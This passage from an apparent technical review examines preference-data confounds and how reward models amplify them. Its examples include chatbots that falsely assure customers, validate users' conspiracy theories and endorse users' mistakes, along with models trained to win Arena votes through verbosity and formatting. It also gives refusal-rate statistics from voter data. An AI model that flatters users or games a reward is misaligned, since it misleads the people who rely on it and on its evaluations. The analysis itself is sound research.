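But the simulator's predictions still have to be right more often than wrong. Suppose a chatbot falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution, which the customer requires, and leaves the customer 90% sure that it does. If it did, it would be the cheapest suitable option. The foresight value of buying it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. An honest answer would lead the customer to buy nothing, for a value of 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the false answer wins 69% of comparisons.

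If a simulator predicts a 90% chance that the television will disappoint, the hindsight value is −0.8 and the false answer wins only 31% of the time. If it predicts a 50% chance, the two answers tie. Below 50%, the labels reward the false answer again, even though the chatbot has done nothing to influence the simulator.

Using the chatbot's own model as the simulator also risks repeating the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly rates a car's gearbox as sound, it may reassure the buyer and then predict a good outcome. Hiding the conversation from the simulator doesn't help, because both mistakes come from the same error. Predicting whether a shopper will get a listed feature is also much easier than predicting how a marriage will go after a piece of advice, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect.

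Their mathematical result concerns a different source of error, the point at which the simulation stops. Suppose the reward at each step varies within a range of width R, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is less than 1. Ignoring everything after step N can then change the comparison between two responses by at most

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the limit is 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty, on a scale where two responses can differ by at most 10. A long enough simulation therefore captures nearly everything that matters, but only if it is accurate.

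### Asking again after use

A developer can wait for the real outcome instead of using the simulator. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Sproul and colleagues, 2026) presents BITE, a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation when it ends and again later. BITE decides when to ask again by checking the user's Gmail for a message that is on the same topic as the conversation and shares many words with it. A hotel booking might prompt a second rating of some travel advice.

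Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, 71 of which received both ratings, about 44 hours apart on average. Most of the captured activity was homework.

| Rating (1–5) | Rose | Fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 |

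More ratings fell than rose on all five measures, but only the drop in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045). If nothing had really changed and the measures were independent, there would still be about a 23% chance of at least one result below 0.05. The p-value for clarity was 0.068 even though all 29 changes were downward, which suggests that the test counted people rather than ratings and that only a few people changed their ratings.

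Interviews helped explain why ratings fell. One participant had told colleagues what ChatGPT said about a workplace policy, then learned from one of them that the policy no longer applied. Another found a recipe confusing when she tried to cook it, although she hadn't rated that conversation in BITE. New information like this is a good reason to revise a rating.

Other revisions may have had no such reason. A matching email doesn't prove that the person acted on the advice. BITE also asked people whether they would now rate the conversation differently, which may have encouraged them to find fault. The study had no comparison group that rated conversations twice without any event in between, so some of the changes could be the usual variation in people's answers when they are asked the same question twice.

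### Which judgment should count?

Later judgments are expensive. BITE's participants earned between $40 and $100 each, or about $4.50 to $11 per pair of ratings, although the money also paid for a daily diary. Hosking's crowdworkers earned £0.60 for checking a pair of responses. Many outcomes also take far longer than two days to appear, and Denton and colleagues note that they are hard to trace to a particular response when so much else is going on in a person's life.

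Simulation is cheaper and faster than collecting delayed judgments, but it may be wrong. A developer could also collect a small number of delayed judgments and compare them with immediate ones from the same people. If the two agree about recipes but differ about large purchases, for example, the developer would need to pay for delayed judgments only on large purchases.

Knowing the outcome can distort a judgment as well as inform it. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. A buyer whose gearbox fails may blame a response that correctly told her the risk was small. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish this bias from better judgment or changed expectations, and suggest comparing later ratings with objective results, which in this example would include whether the gearbox failed.

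Luck can mislead even a rater with no hindsight bias. Suppose one in five cars of this model has the gearbox fault, and an inspection always finds it in time for the buyer to walk away. Skipping the inspection costs £360 on average (a fifth of £1,800), so paying £150 for it is the better advice. But if every buyer skips it, four in five will have no trouble and save £150. If each judges by her own result, 80% will prefer the reassuring response. Pairwise labels count each preference as one vote and don't record how much more the fifth buyer lost than each of the others saved.

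The remedy is to judge the advice by a range of outcomes instead of one. A developer could tell raters what happened to 100 buyers who followed each response, or multiply the losses by their probabilities, as the hindsight value does. Both methods require a reliable estimate of how often the gearbox fails.

Another objection is that putting later judgment ahead of immediate approval is paternalistic. An adult who wants the car and understands the risk may be entitled to the answer she prefers, and a developer who overrides her choice substitutes its own idea of her welfare. Denton and colleagues, who argue for longer-term measures, accept this objection and don't want to replace immediate preferences with one fixed idea of what is good for people. They also point out that recommendation systems moved from counting clicks to measuring whether users kept coming back, which can reward addiction.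 Delayed ratings are less paternalistic than a developer's own idea of welfare because the user remains the judge.

Whether immediate approval or later judgment is the better measure depends on what the developer wants to measure. If someone asks for a joke or a few kind words after a bad day, the developer mostly wants to measure how the response feels to read. When someone asks whether to buy a car, the developer usually wants to know whether the advice served them well, which the buyer can judge better after driving the car for a few months.

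Waiting doesn't guarantee an independent judgment, however, because the response may have changed the person judging it. *Who's in Charge?* describes users who adopted and then acted on conspiracy theories that the chatbot had validated. Someone who still believes the theory a month later would probably rate the conversation highly again. A person whom a chatbot has persuaded not to apologise after a quarrel may never find out that an apology would have worked. In such cases the user's second rating needs to be checked against evidence that the chatbot didn't supply, such as the other person's account of the quarrel.

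## Discovering which features a dataset rewards

Researchers already suspected length, tone and agreement with the user as confounds when they measured them. A regression on features chosen in advance can't find a confound that nobody thought to include, such as mentions of sustainability. In Community Alignment, the dataset with raters from five countries, when only one of two responses emphasised eco-friendly options, that response was 34 percentage points less likely to win than the other.

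Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) found in *What's In My Human Feedback?* that raters tended to reject responses that brought up environmental sustainability. Their method, WIMHF, builds its own list of features from the responses. Raters were probably rejecting advice that had little to do with the question. For example, one user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing response recommended renting or thrift shopping because it was eco-friendly. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn to penalise sustainability in general, even when a user asks about it.

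### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva and colleagues call a feature a measurable preference if it varies between the paired responses, and an expressed preference if it predicts which response raters choose. If both responses in every pair are equally polite, the labels can't show whether raters value politeness.

Which preferences a dataset can measure depends on how the developer generates the responses. PRISM and Community Alignment gave raters the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment asked a single model for four responses with diverse values, so its responses differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options. A developer can check for such differences before paying for labels, because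 the check needs only the responses.

### How WIMHF finds and names features

For each pair, the method first subtracts the embedding of response B from that of response A. The resulting 1,536 numbers represent how the two texts differ, but a human reader can't interpret them.

A sparse autoencoder then makes these differences easier to interpret. It is a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active features. Movva and colleagues trained one with 32 features on each dataset, and about four are active for a typical pair. Because the network has so few features, it has to use them for differences that recur across many pairs. A feature's value is positive when A has more of it and negative when B does.

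To name each feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs with very high values of it and describes what separates the two responses, for example "uses emojis". GPT-5 mini then tests the description by reading 300 other pairs and judging which response fits it better. The researchers keep the feature only if these judgments correlate significantly with the feature's values. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features in a dataset passed, compared with 4.9 when the researchers replaced the autoencoder with principal components, a standard way to summarise data with many dimensions.

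Finally, a separate regression for each feature tests whether it predicts the label:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + β × feature difference + γ × length difference)

The length difference is in words, and α is a constant. Both differences are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. A positive β means that raters tended to choose the response with more of the feature when the two responses were equally long. Movva and colleagues also convert each β into a change in win rate, which is the difference between A's chance of winning when A has more of the feature and its chance when B has more.

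### What raters rewarded in seven datasets

The table gives some of these changes in percentage points. Reddit's labels come from upvotes on people's comments, PKU-SafeRLHF is a safety dataset, and Tulu 3 is a mixture used to train open models.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Markdown headings, lists and bold | +19 |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Direct, practical suggestions | +36 |
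| Community Alignment | Prose instead of lists | −48 |
| Helpful-Harmless | Neutral tone without profanity | +14 |
| Helpful-Harmless | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Informative answer of several sentences | +44 |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Reddit | Concise, direct advice | +31 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 |
| Tulu 3 | Coherent, fluent language | +43 |

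Some preferences conflict between datasets. Arena's voters marked down refusals, while PKU-SafeRLHF's labels rank responses lower if they should have been refusals. Developers often combine several datasets, so they may train a model on contradictory labels without knowing it.

To compare raters' tastes, the researchers had GPT-5 mini check 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets for the same 12 features. Flippant jokes raised a response's chance of winning on Reddit and Arena but lowered it among the paid raters of Helpful-Harmless. Arena's voters liked an informal tone, while PRISM's raters disliked it more than any other feature tested. The raters may differ less than these results suggest, because people wrote the jokes on Reddit, while early language models wrote those in Helpful-Harmless.

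The features predict choices fairly well. Movva and colleagues measured this with AUC, the probability that a predictor scores a random pair that response A won higher than a random pair that response B won. Guessing gives 0.5. Across five datasets, the sparse features averaged 0.672 and a reward model trained on the same labels averaged 0.766. The gap was small on Arena (0.700 versus 0.716) but large on Helpful-Harmless (0.587 versus 0.789), where the features miss most of what the reward model learned. Much of that was already missing from the embeddings, which reached only 0.647 without the autoencoder.

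Some Community Alignment raters also wrote down why they chose a response. One picked a bike-tour itinerary because its list format was easier to follow. In 60.4% of 5,000 cases, the written reason matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features chosen at random. GPT-5 judged the matches and ignored direction, so praise for a list would count as a match with a feature for prose. The result is therefore evidence that WIMHF finds attributes raters care about, but not that it measures their preferences correctly.

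### Relabelling the refusals in Arena

A developer who knows which pairs contain an unwanted feature can change the labels on only those pairs. Movva and colleagues took the 1,000 Arena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, swapped the chosen and rejected responses, and trained a small reward model on the result. The swap raised accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, from 8.9% to 46.2%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model trained on the original labels had been favouring unsafe answers. Performance on other subjects, including maths and instruction following, did not change significantly.

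The same swap changed the leaderboard rankings, moving 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points on the Elo scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, enough to pass Gemini 1.5 Pro.

These votes were not mistakes, though. In one pair, a user asked for an interview with a plane-crash survivor who had apparently eaten the other passengers. One model wrote the interview, the other refused, and the voter chose the interview. Movva and colleagues class that choice as unsafe, but another developer might accept a model writing dark fiction. Swapping the label replaces the voter's judgment with the developer's, so someone should read a sample of the pairs first.

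### Raters who prefer paragraphs

Features found this way can also show where raters disagree. Movva and colleagues estimated a β for each Community Alignment rater on each feature, using a mixed-effects model like the one Hou and colleagues applied to citations.

Raters differed most in how they weighted prose instead of lists. The average weight was −0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.42 between raters, compared with 0.22 for the next most divisive features. If response A is one unit more prose-like than response B and they are otherwise equal, the average rater picks A 41% of the time. A rater whose weight is one standard deviation above the average picks A 51% of the time, and a rater one standard deviation below picks it 31% of the time. Prose had the most negative effect in the whole dataset, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of raters prefer paragraphs.

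Learning a rater's weight on this one feature from 16 of their conversations improved AUC on their other conversations by 1.1%. The gain is small, but the method lets a developer personalise layout without personalising political content. A black-box model fitted to each user might also learn to echo the user's politics.

### Principles and traits

Other methods describe a dataset in words from the start. Constitutional AI trains a model with feedback based on a written list of principles. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, work backwards from existing labels to a list that could have produced them. They look for the constitution c, with at most n principles, that maximises

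agreement(original labels, labels from a language model that follows c)

A language model reads individual comparisons and proposes principles that would explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, and has a language model apply each of these to the whole dataset. It then keeps the principles that are relevant to at least 10% of pairs and predict more labels correctly than incorrectly.

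On ordinary human labels from AlpacaEval, GPT-4o did about as well without a constitution as with one, probably because its preferences already broadly matched the raters'. In a harder test with every label reversed, GPT-4o alone agreed with 27% of the labels, but with principles extracted from 65 pairs it agreed with 66% on new pairs, so the principles had clearly captured something about the labels. Even so, Findeis and colleagues describe a constitution as a "lossy", non-unique summary, since quite different lists of principles could reproduce the same choices.

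Movva and colleagues compared WIMHF with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, taking each method's top ten features per dataset. In regressions that controlled for length, 43 of WIMHF's 50 features were significant, compared with 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI. Inverse Constitutional AI missed both the Markdown and the refusal effects in Arena, and its principles tended to be broader, such as addressing the request with creativity and clarity. It did better than WIMHF on PKU-SafeRLHF, where eight of its features remained significant when the regression included both methods' features, compared with four of WIMHF's.

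Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, mostly use a fixed list of 40 traits, though their toolkit can also generate new ones with Inverse Constitutional AI. Gemini 2.5 Flash judges which response in a pair shows more of each trait, or whether there is no difference. The toolkit then compares its answers with people's votes:

strength = (2 × agreement − 1) × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the responses differ on the trait. Agreement is how often, within those pairs, voters chose the response with more of it. In 10,000 Arena conversations from mid-2024, one response had more structured formatting in 71% of pairs, and voters chose that response in 62% of those pairs. Together, these figures give a strength of 0.17, the highest of any trait.

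Strength can make a rare but decisive trait look unimportant. Refusals distinguished the responses in only 7% of the Arena pairs. In those pairs the refusing response won about one time in eight, yet the strength of refusal is just −0.05. A developer worried about safety should therefore look at agreement and relevance separately. The low relevance may also explain why Inverse Constitutional AI missed refusals, since by default it discards principles that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs.

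The results also depend on the AI judge. Two of the researchers labelled ten traits in 101 pairs. Where they and Gemini both marked a difference, they agreed on its direction 88% of the time on average, but only 64% of the time for factual accuracy. Gemini also tended to rate longer, better-formatted and more confident responses as more accurate. Those responses may have been more accurate, or the judge may have its own halo effect. The apparent reward for accuracy in Arena (strength 0.11) is therefore uncertain.

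### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download on 5 April 2025. Around the same time, Chatbot Arena was testing a different version, labelled "Experimental". Users noticed that the two behaved differently, and the Arena version drew criticism for its long answers full of emojis. A good score for one version is weak evidence about the other, so people choosing a model needed to know how much the two differed.

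Findeis and colleagues could no longer query the Arena version, but Arena had published a set of that version's responses. They gave the same prompts to the public version and had Gemini compare each pair of responses. The last column of the table shows how strongly each trait distinguishes the Arena version, where 1 would mean the Arena version always showed more of the trait. The other columns describe the mid-2024 Arena votes, with win rates calculated from the published agreement scores.

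| Trait | Arena pairs that differed | Win rate with more of the trait | Arena Maverick against public Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose | 96% | 58.0% | 0.97 |
| Bold and italics | 60% | 56.5% | 0.96 |
| Enthusiastic | 18% | 58.5% | 0.95 |
| Engages with the user | 34% | 51.0% | 0.95 |
| Personal pronouns | 48% | 48.5% | 0.94 |
| Follows the requested format | 26% | 63.5% | −0.14 |
| Formal | 46% | 53.0% | −0.37 |

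The two versions wrote very differently. A strength of 0.97 means that the Arena version was more verbose in at least 97% of pairs.

Voters tended to reward length, bold text and enthusiasm, three of the Arena version's most distinctive traits. Enthusiasm had a strength of only 0.03 in the 2024 votes because the two responses rarely differed in it, but when they did, the more enthusiastic one won 58.5% of the time. A model that is enthusiastic in almost every answer could benefit from that preference much more often. However, the Arena version's traits only partly matched voters' preferences. Voters showed little or no preference for engagement or personal pronouns, and it was less formal and followed formats less strictly, which, if anything, would have lost it votes.

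The comparison can't show whether Meta designed the Arena version to win votes. It also can't show how many votes the style earned, because nobody voted between the two versions. Arena's finding that the experimental version ranked lower after controlling for style and sentiment is better evidence that its style helped.

### What these methods can miss

All three methods find correlations. WIMHF's estimate for Markdown in Arena is large even with length held constant, whereas formatting had little weight in LMSYS's analysis once the regression included length. The two analyses used different votes and different measures of formatting. LMSYS also estimated an overall score for each language model and WIMHF doesn't, so WIMHF's estimate for Markdown may partly reflect the quality of the better models. Movva and colleagues note that a reward model can learn a feature whether or not that feature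 caused the raters' choices, so non-causal correlations are still worth knowing about.

The feature names are also approximate. With 300 test pairs, a description can pass WIMHF's significance test with a correlation of only about 0.18, and the average was 0.33. The refusal feature, for example, was active in 16% of Arena pairs, more than twice as many as Gemini identified as differing on refusal. Its effect implies that the refusing response won about 35% of the time, rather than one time in eight. The feature probably includes many evasive answers that were not outright refusals. WIMHF also controls for length, which removes part of the effect if refusals lose partly because they are short. Reading pairs with high, middling and low values is the best way to find out what a feature covers.

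WIMHF misses some features. With 128 features instead of 32, it found 72 distinct ones in Community Alignment, up from 24, although many of the additional features were redundant. A more serious gap is that it doesn't measure accuracy. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding, partly because embeddings are unlikely to represent correctness. WIMHF can therefore show that raters reward lists, but not whether they do so at the expense of accuracy.

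Developers also can't tell from a dataset whether annotators reward a feature that never varies in it. If every response sounds confident, the developer would have to generate some less confident ones and collect new labels.

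## How reward models learn and enlarge a confound

When raters slightly favour longer answers, their labels contain a modest confound, but a language model trained on those labels can end up writing long answers almost every time. The reward model can exaggerate the raters' preference, and training the language model to score highly can exaggerate it further.

### Picking the best of 16 responses

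The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that

reward = quality + 0.5 × style

and that quality and style vary independently between responses, each following a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this means that a response with a style lead of 1 and equal quality wins 62% of comparisons.

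The variance of the reward is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25, so its standard deviation is 1.12. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected response has an average reward of 1.97. Quality accounts for 1/1.25, or 80%, of the variance, so it contributes 80% of that reward, or 1.58, and style contributes the other 0.39. Because style has a weight of 0.5, the selected response's style is on average 0.79 above the mean.

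About 41% of the selected responses are more than one standard deviation above average in style, compared with 16% of the model's ordinary responses. Selecting on quality alone would have raised quality by 1.77, so the confound also reduces the gain in quality.

Style can rise much more when the candidates are all about equally good, as they might be for an easy question. If the standard deviation of quality is 0.3 instead of 1, the same selection with the same reward formula raises style by 1.51 and quality by only 0.27. Real training may often resemble this case, because a model can change its formatting more easily than it can improve its content, as *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) points out.

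### The covariance condition

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training increases a behaviour. Given RLHF's usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal result of training is to reweight that model's responses:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(k × reward)

A larger k means stronger training. Let g measure how much a response shows some behaviour. For each prompt,

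change in average g = Cov(g, e^(k × reward)) / average of e^(k × reward)

where the covariance and the average are over the starting model's responses. A behaviour therefore becomes more common if the responses that show it tend to get larger weights, even if the behaviour isn't what earned them a high reward. In the example above, training of strength k raises quality by k and style by 0.5k.

Best-of-N sampling has a similar formula, N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)), where U is the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than the given one. With style as g and N = 16, the formula gives the same 0.79.

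For sycophancy, g is 1 if the response endorses a user's false belief and 0 if it corrects that belief. Weak training makes agreement more common if agreeing responses score higher on average than correcting ones. Stronger training gives more weight to the highest scores, so it can instead make agreement less common.

Suppose half the starting model's responses correct the user and score 1. The other half agree with the user, and 90% of these score 0 while 10% score 4. Agreeing responses average 0.4, so weak training (k = 0.25) lowers the rate of agreement from 50% to 47.7%. Stronger training (k = 1) raises it to 70.1%, because the highest-scoring responses all agree with the user. A developer who tested only the weakly trained model would conclude that the reward discourages sycophancy.

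The size of the change also depends on the starting model. If that model nearly always corrects the mistake, it produces few agreeing responses to reweight, so agreement hardly rises unless the reward model scores those responses very highly.

Shapira and colleagues also trace the gap in average reward to the labels. With unlimited data that fit the Bradley-Terry model, agreeing responses get the higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds of raters choosing an agreeing response over a correcting one are positive. Agreeing responses can therefore win most comparisons and still get the lower average reward. Suppose 90% of them beat a correcting response 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing responses then win 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so correcting responses get a slightly higher average reward.

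To see how common such gaps are, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them. Responses that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made these responses more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

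The results support the link between the reward and the trained model's behaviour. They are weaker evidence about raters, because the experiments measured the scores of reward models and not the labels those models were trained on. The reward also favoured correction on most prompts, so the overall effect of training depends on which prompts it uses.

### Length in early RLHF experiments

Length was the first confound that researchers traced through the whole process in detail. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets. WebGPT has human labels, Stack uses upvotes on technical Stack Exchange questions, and RLCD has pairs generated automatically by prompting for a good or a bad response.

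In WebGPT, annotators preferred the longer answer in only 55.7% of pairs. But the scores of a reward model trained on those labels correlated with length at 0.72. After reinforcement learning, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230.

The researchers then compared rewards before and after training for answers in the same 20-token length band. On WebGPT, only 2% of the total gain in reward came from improvements within these bands, and the rest came from longer answers. The share within bands was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were already close to the length limit.

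In another experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only how close an answer came to a target length. The resulting models beat the starting model about as often as ordinary RLHF did: 56% versus 58% on WebGPT, 59% versus 58% on Stack and 64% versus 63% on RLCD. Language models judged these comparisons and may have been biased towards longer answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because on WebGPT, choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer answers than training on the formula (141 tokens versus 118) but won only 48% of comparisons.

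The weak tilt in the labels may have had such a large effect because a fairly small number of pairs, those in which length predicts the label well, shaped much of what the WebGPT reward model learned. The model predicted only 61.5% of held-out labels correctly, so it had learned little from most pairs. Singhal and colleagues found that it gave the two responses nearly equal scores in most of the training data. Where the scores differed widely, it usually scored the longer response higher, even when the label favoured the shorter one.

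The experiments used models that are old and datasets that are small by current standards. They show how a reward model can fail, but not how much of the progress in today's chatbots comes from longer answers.

### Less than 1% of biased data

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues measured how much biased data it takes to shift a reward model. They removed every pair containing the format they were studying from UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated by GPT-4. They then added a few pairs in which the two responses were identical except that the preferred one had bold type or a list. The table shows how often the resulting reward model scored the formatted version higher in new pairs of this kind.

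| Biased pairs added | Bold | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

A share of 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. So few were enough partly because Zhang, Xiong and colleagues had removed all other examples of the format. The added pairs were therefore the only direct evidence about it, and the formatted response won in all of them. In an ordinary dataset, pairs in which the plainer response wins would counteract some of the effect. The experiment is more like a dataset in which a feature is rare, such as one where only 2% of responses use bold type. A few pairs can then determine how the reward model treats that feature.

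The researchers also used these reward models to train language models. Offline training, which scores one fixed batch of responses, increased the use of bold type and lists. Online training, in which the language model writes new responses for the reward model to score throughout training, increased it further with the same number of scored prompts. One online method produced about as much formatting after a third of the prompts as offline training did after all of them. Each round of online training starts from a model that uses more formatting, so the next batch contains more formatted responses to reward.

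### Five features in counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared reward models' preferences with people's on the same controlled pairs. They studied five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A response counted as vague if it touched on many aspects of a topic without saying anything specific about them.

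A language model that adds jargon to an answer may also smooth its grammar or change its tone, so comparing the rewrite with the original would mix these changes with the effect of the jargon. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each answer twice, first to add the feature being tested and then to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other so that both texts carried the side effects of rewriting.

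They did this for 100 questions per feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. Online participants judged four of the features, and three of the researchers judged vagueness because the questions were technical. The paper reports two measures:

skew = share of pairs in which the model scores the version with more of the feature higher

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the model disagrees with the human majority

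On average, the four reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, whereas people chose it 33.7% of the time. The reward models chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. They chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. The reward models chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did.

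Miscalibration averaged 39.4% and was above 50% for jargon and vagueness. It is hard to interpret for length and sycophancy, because the raters agreed with one another no more than chance would predict. The paper counts a unanimous vote as full agreement and a 2–1 split as two-thirds, so random votes from three raters would average 75%. Agreement was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. A reward model can't be expected to match a majority that might change with three new raters. The differences in skew are better evidence, because they average over all the pairs.

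Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three general-purpose language models as judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. All the models in the study are now at least a year old. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) presents newer reward models, which their developers claim resist style biases, based on standard benchmark results.

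### Who taught the reward models?

To find the source of these biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the dataset used to train all four reward models. When only one response was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time.

They then correlated the features with preferences in the counterfactual pairs. Across the five features, the average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model, so on average people slightly disliked the features that the reward model scored highly. The paper describes the features as nearly three times as predictive of the model's preferences as of people's, which understates the contrast because the signs are opposite.

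It would be natural to conclude that the original raters had a mild taste for structure and jargon, which the reward models then exaggerated. The paper refers to the training labels as human choices. But people supplied few of them. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, list the sources of the dataset:

| Source | Pairs | Share | What determined the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four sets) | 59,539 | 72.6% | Scores from ArmoRM, another reward model |
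| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10.4% | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 8.8% | People |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 8.2% | A rule applied to GPT-4's labels |

Liu and colleagues' listing of WildGuardMix as human-labelled is doubtful. They used only its training set, and *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 labelled those responses while people checked a sample of 500. Liu and colleagues then applied a rule to the labels, under which a refusal wins if the request is harmful and loses if it is harmless.

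The four reward models used a later version of the dataset with about 77,000 pairs, and people labelled roughly 9% of them. If the sample of 2,500 was random, only about 230 of its labels came from people. The 65.5% figure therefore mostly reflects labels from ArmoRM and GPT-4.

Human tastes could still have reached the dataset indirectly. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained ArmoRM on ratings from eight datasets, starting from an earlier reward model. According to Liu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 supplied more than half the labels in the earlier model's dataset, so people presumably supplied some of the rest.

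ArmoRM may not have rewarded lists themselves. When Zhang, Xiong and colleagues tested it on pairs of responses that differed in only one format, it scored the version with a list higher 50.5% of the time and the version with bold type higher 98% of the time. The structured responses in the training data may also have contained bold type, or may simply have been better.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* is therefore good evidence that reward models can differ from people, but it can't show that careless or superficial raters caused the difference. A developer who finds a bias in a reward model should check who or what produced the labels before retraining the raters. WebGPT is a better example of a bias that came from human labels, but even there the preference for length was far weaker in the labels than in the reward model's scores.

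### Removing or rebalancing the data

Developers can try to correct a confound without collecting new labels. The crudest method is to delete every pair that contains the feature. When Zhang, Xiong and colleagues did this for bold type and lists, they lost 57% of their data. The reward model became nearly neutral towards both formats, but its accuracy fell from 71.4% to 64.4% on a set of difficult chat comparisons and from 83.1% to 75.5% on safety questions.

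Balancing removes only enough pairs to make the longer response win as often as the shorter one. Singhal and colleagues balanced each dataset by length difference so that, for example, the chosen response was 20 tokens longer as often as the rejected one was. They also tried adding pairs in which a rejected response to the right question is preferred to a good response to a different question. These pairs teach the reward model about relevance without targeting length. The table gives each reward model's accuracy on held-out labels and the correlation between its scores and response length.

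| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Mismatched answers added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing removed the correlation on WebGPT and Stack but left the reward model for WebGPT barely better than guessing. Some of the lost accuracy may not be a real loss, because the held-out labels probably favoured length too. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed, perhaps because length can still predict the winner for particular kinds of prompt even when longer and shorter responses win equally often overall.

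Adding mismatched answers reduced the correlation by a third to a half without reducing accuracy. The language model trained with the balanced Stack data wrote 148 tokens on average instead of 257 and beat the ordinary RLHF model 57% of the time. On RLCD, the equivalent model won only 44% of the time.

### Adding counterfactual examples

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct their reward models with new training pairs. They took pairs in which neither response showed a feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected response, and kept the original chosen response as the winner. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, sometimes with extra examples from Chatbot Arena. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

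| Feature | Skew | Miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The method clearly reduced miscalibration for vagueness and jargon, but its effects on the other three features could be due to chance. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

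The new pairs always put the feature in the losing response, so they teach the reward model to penalize the feature rather than ignore it. This is useful if the model overvalues jargon. But the reward models already chose structured responses about as often as people did, and sycophantic ones less often, so penalizing both features moved the models away from human preferences. A developer could instead add the feature to the chosen response in some pairs and to the rejected one in others.

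Correcting one bias can also leave another in place or make it worse. The OffsetBias data includes rejected responses that look well-formed but contain errors, to stop reward models from relying on cues such as length. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues tested a reward model before and after further training on this data. After the training, the model chose responses with bold type less often (77.5%, down from 95.5%) but chose responses with lists more often (84%, up from 68.5%).

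### Penalising the feature during training

Another approach keeps the data and changes how the reward model learns from it. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues split the reward into two parts:

reward = content score + format score

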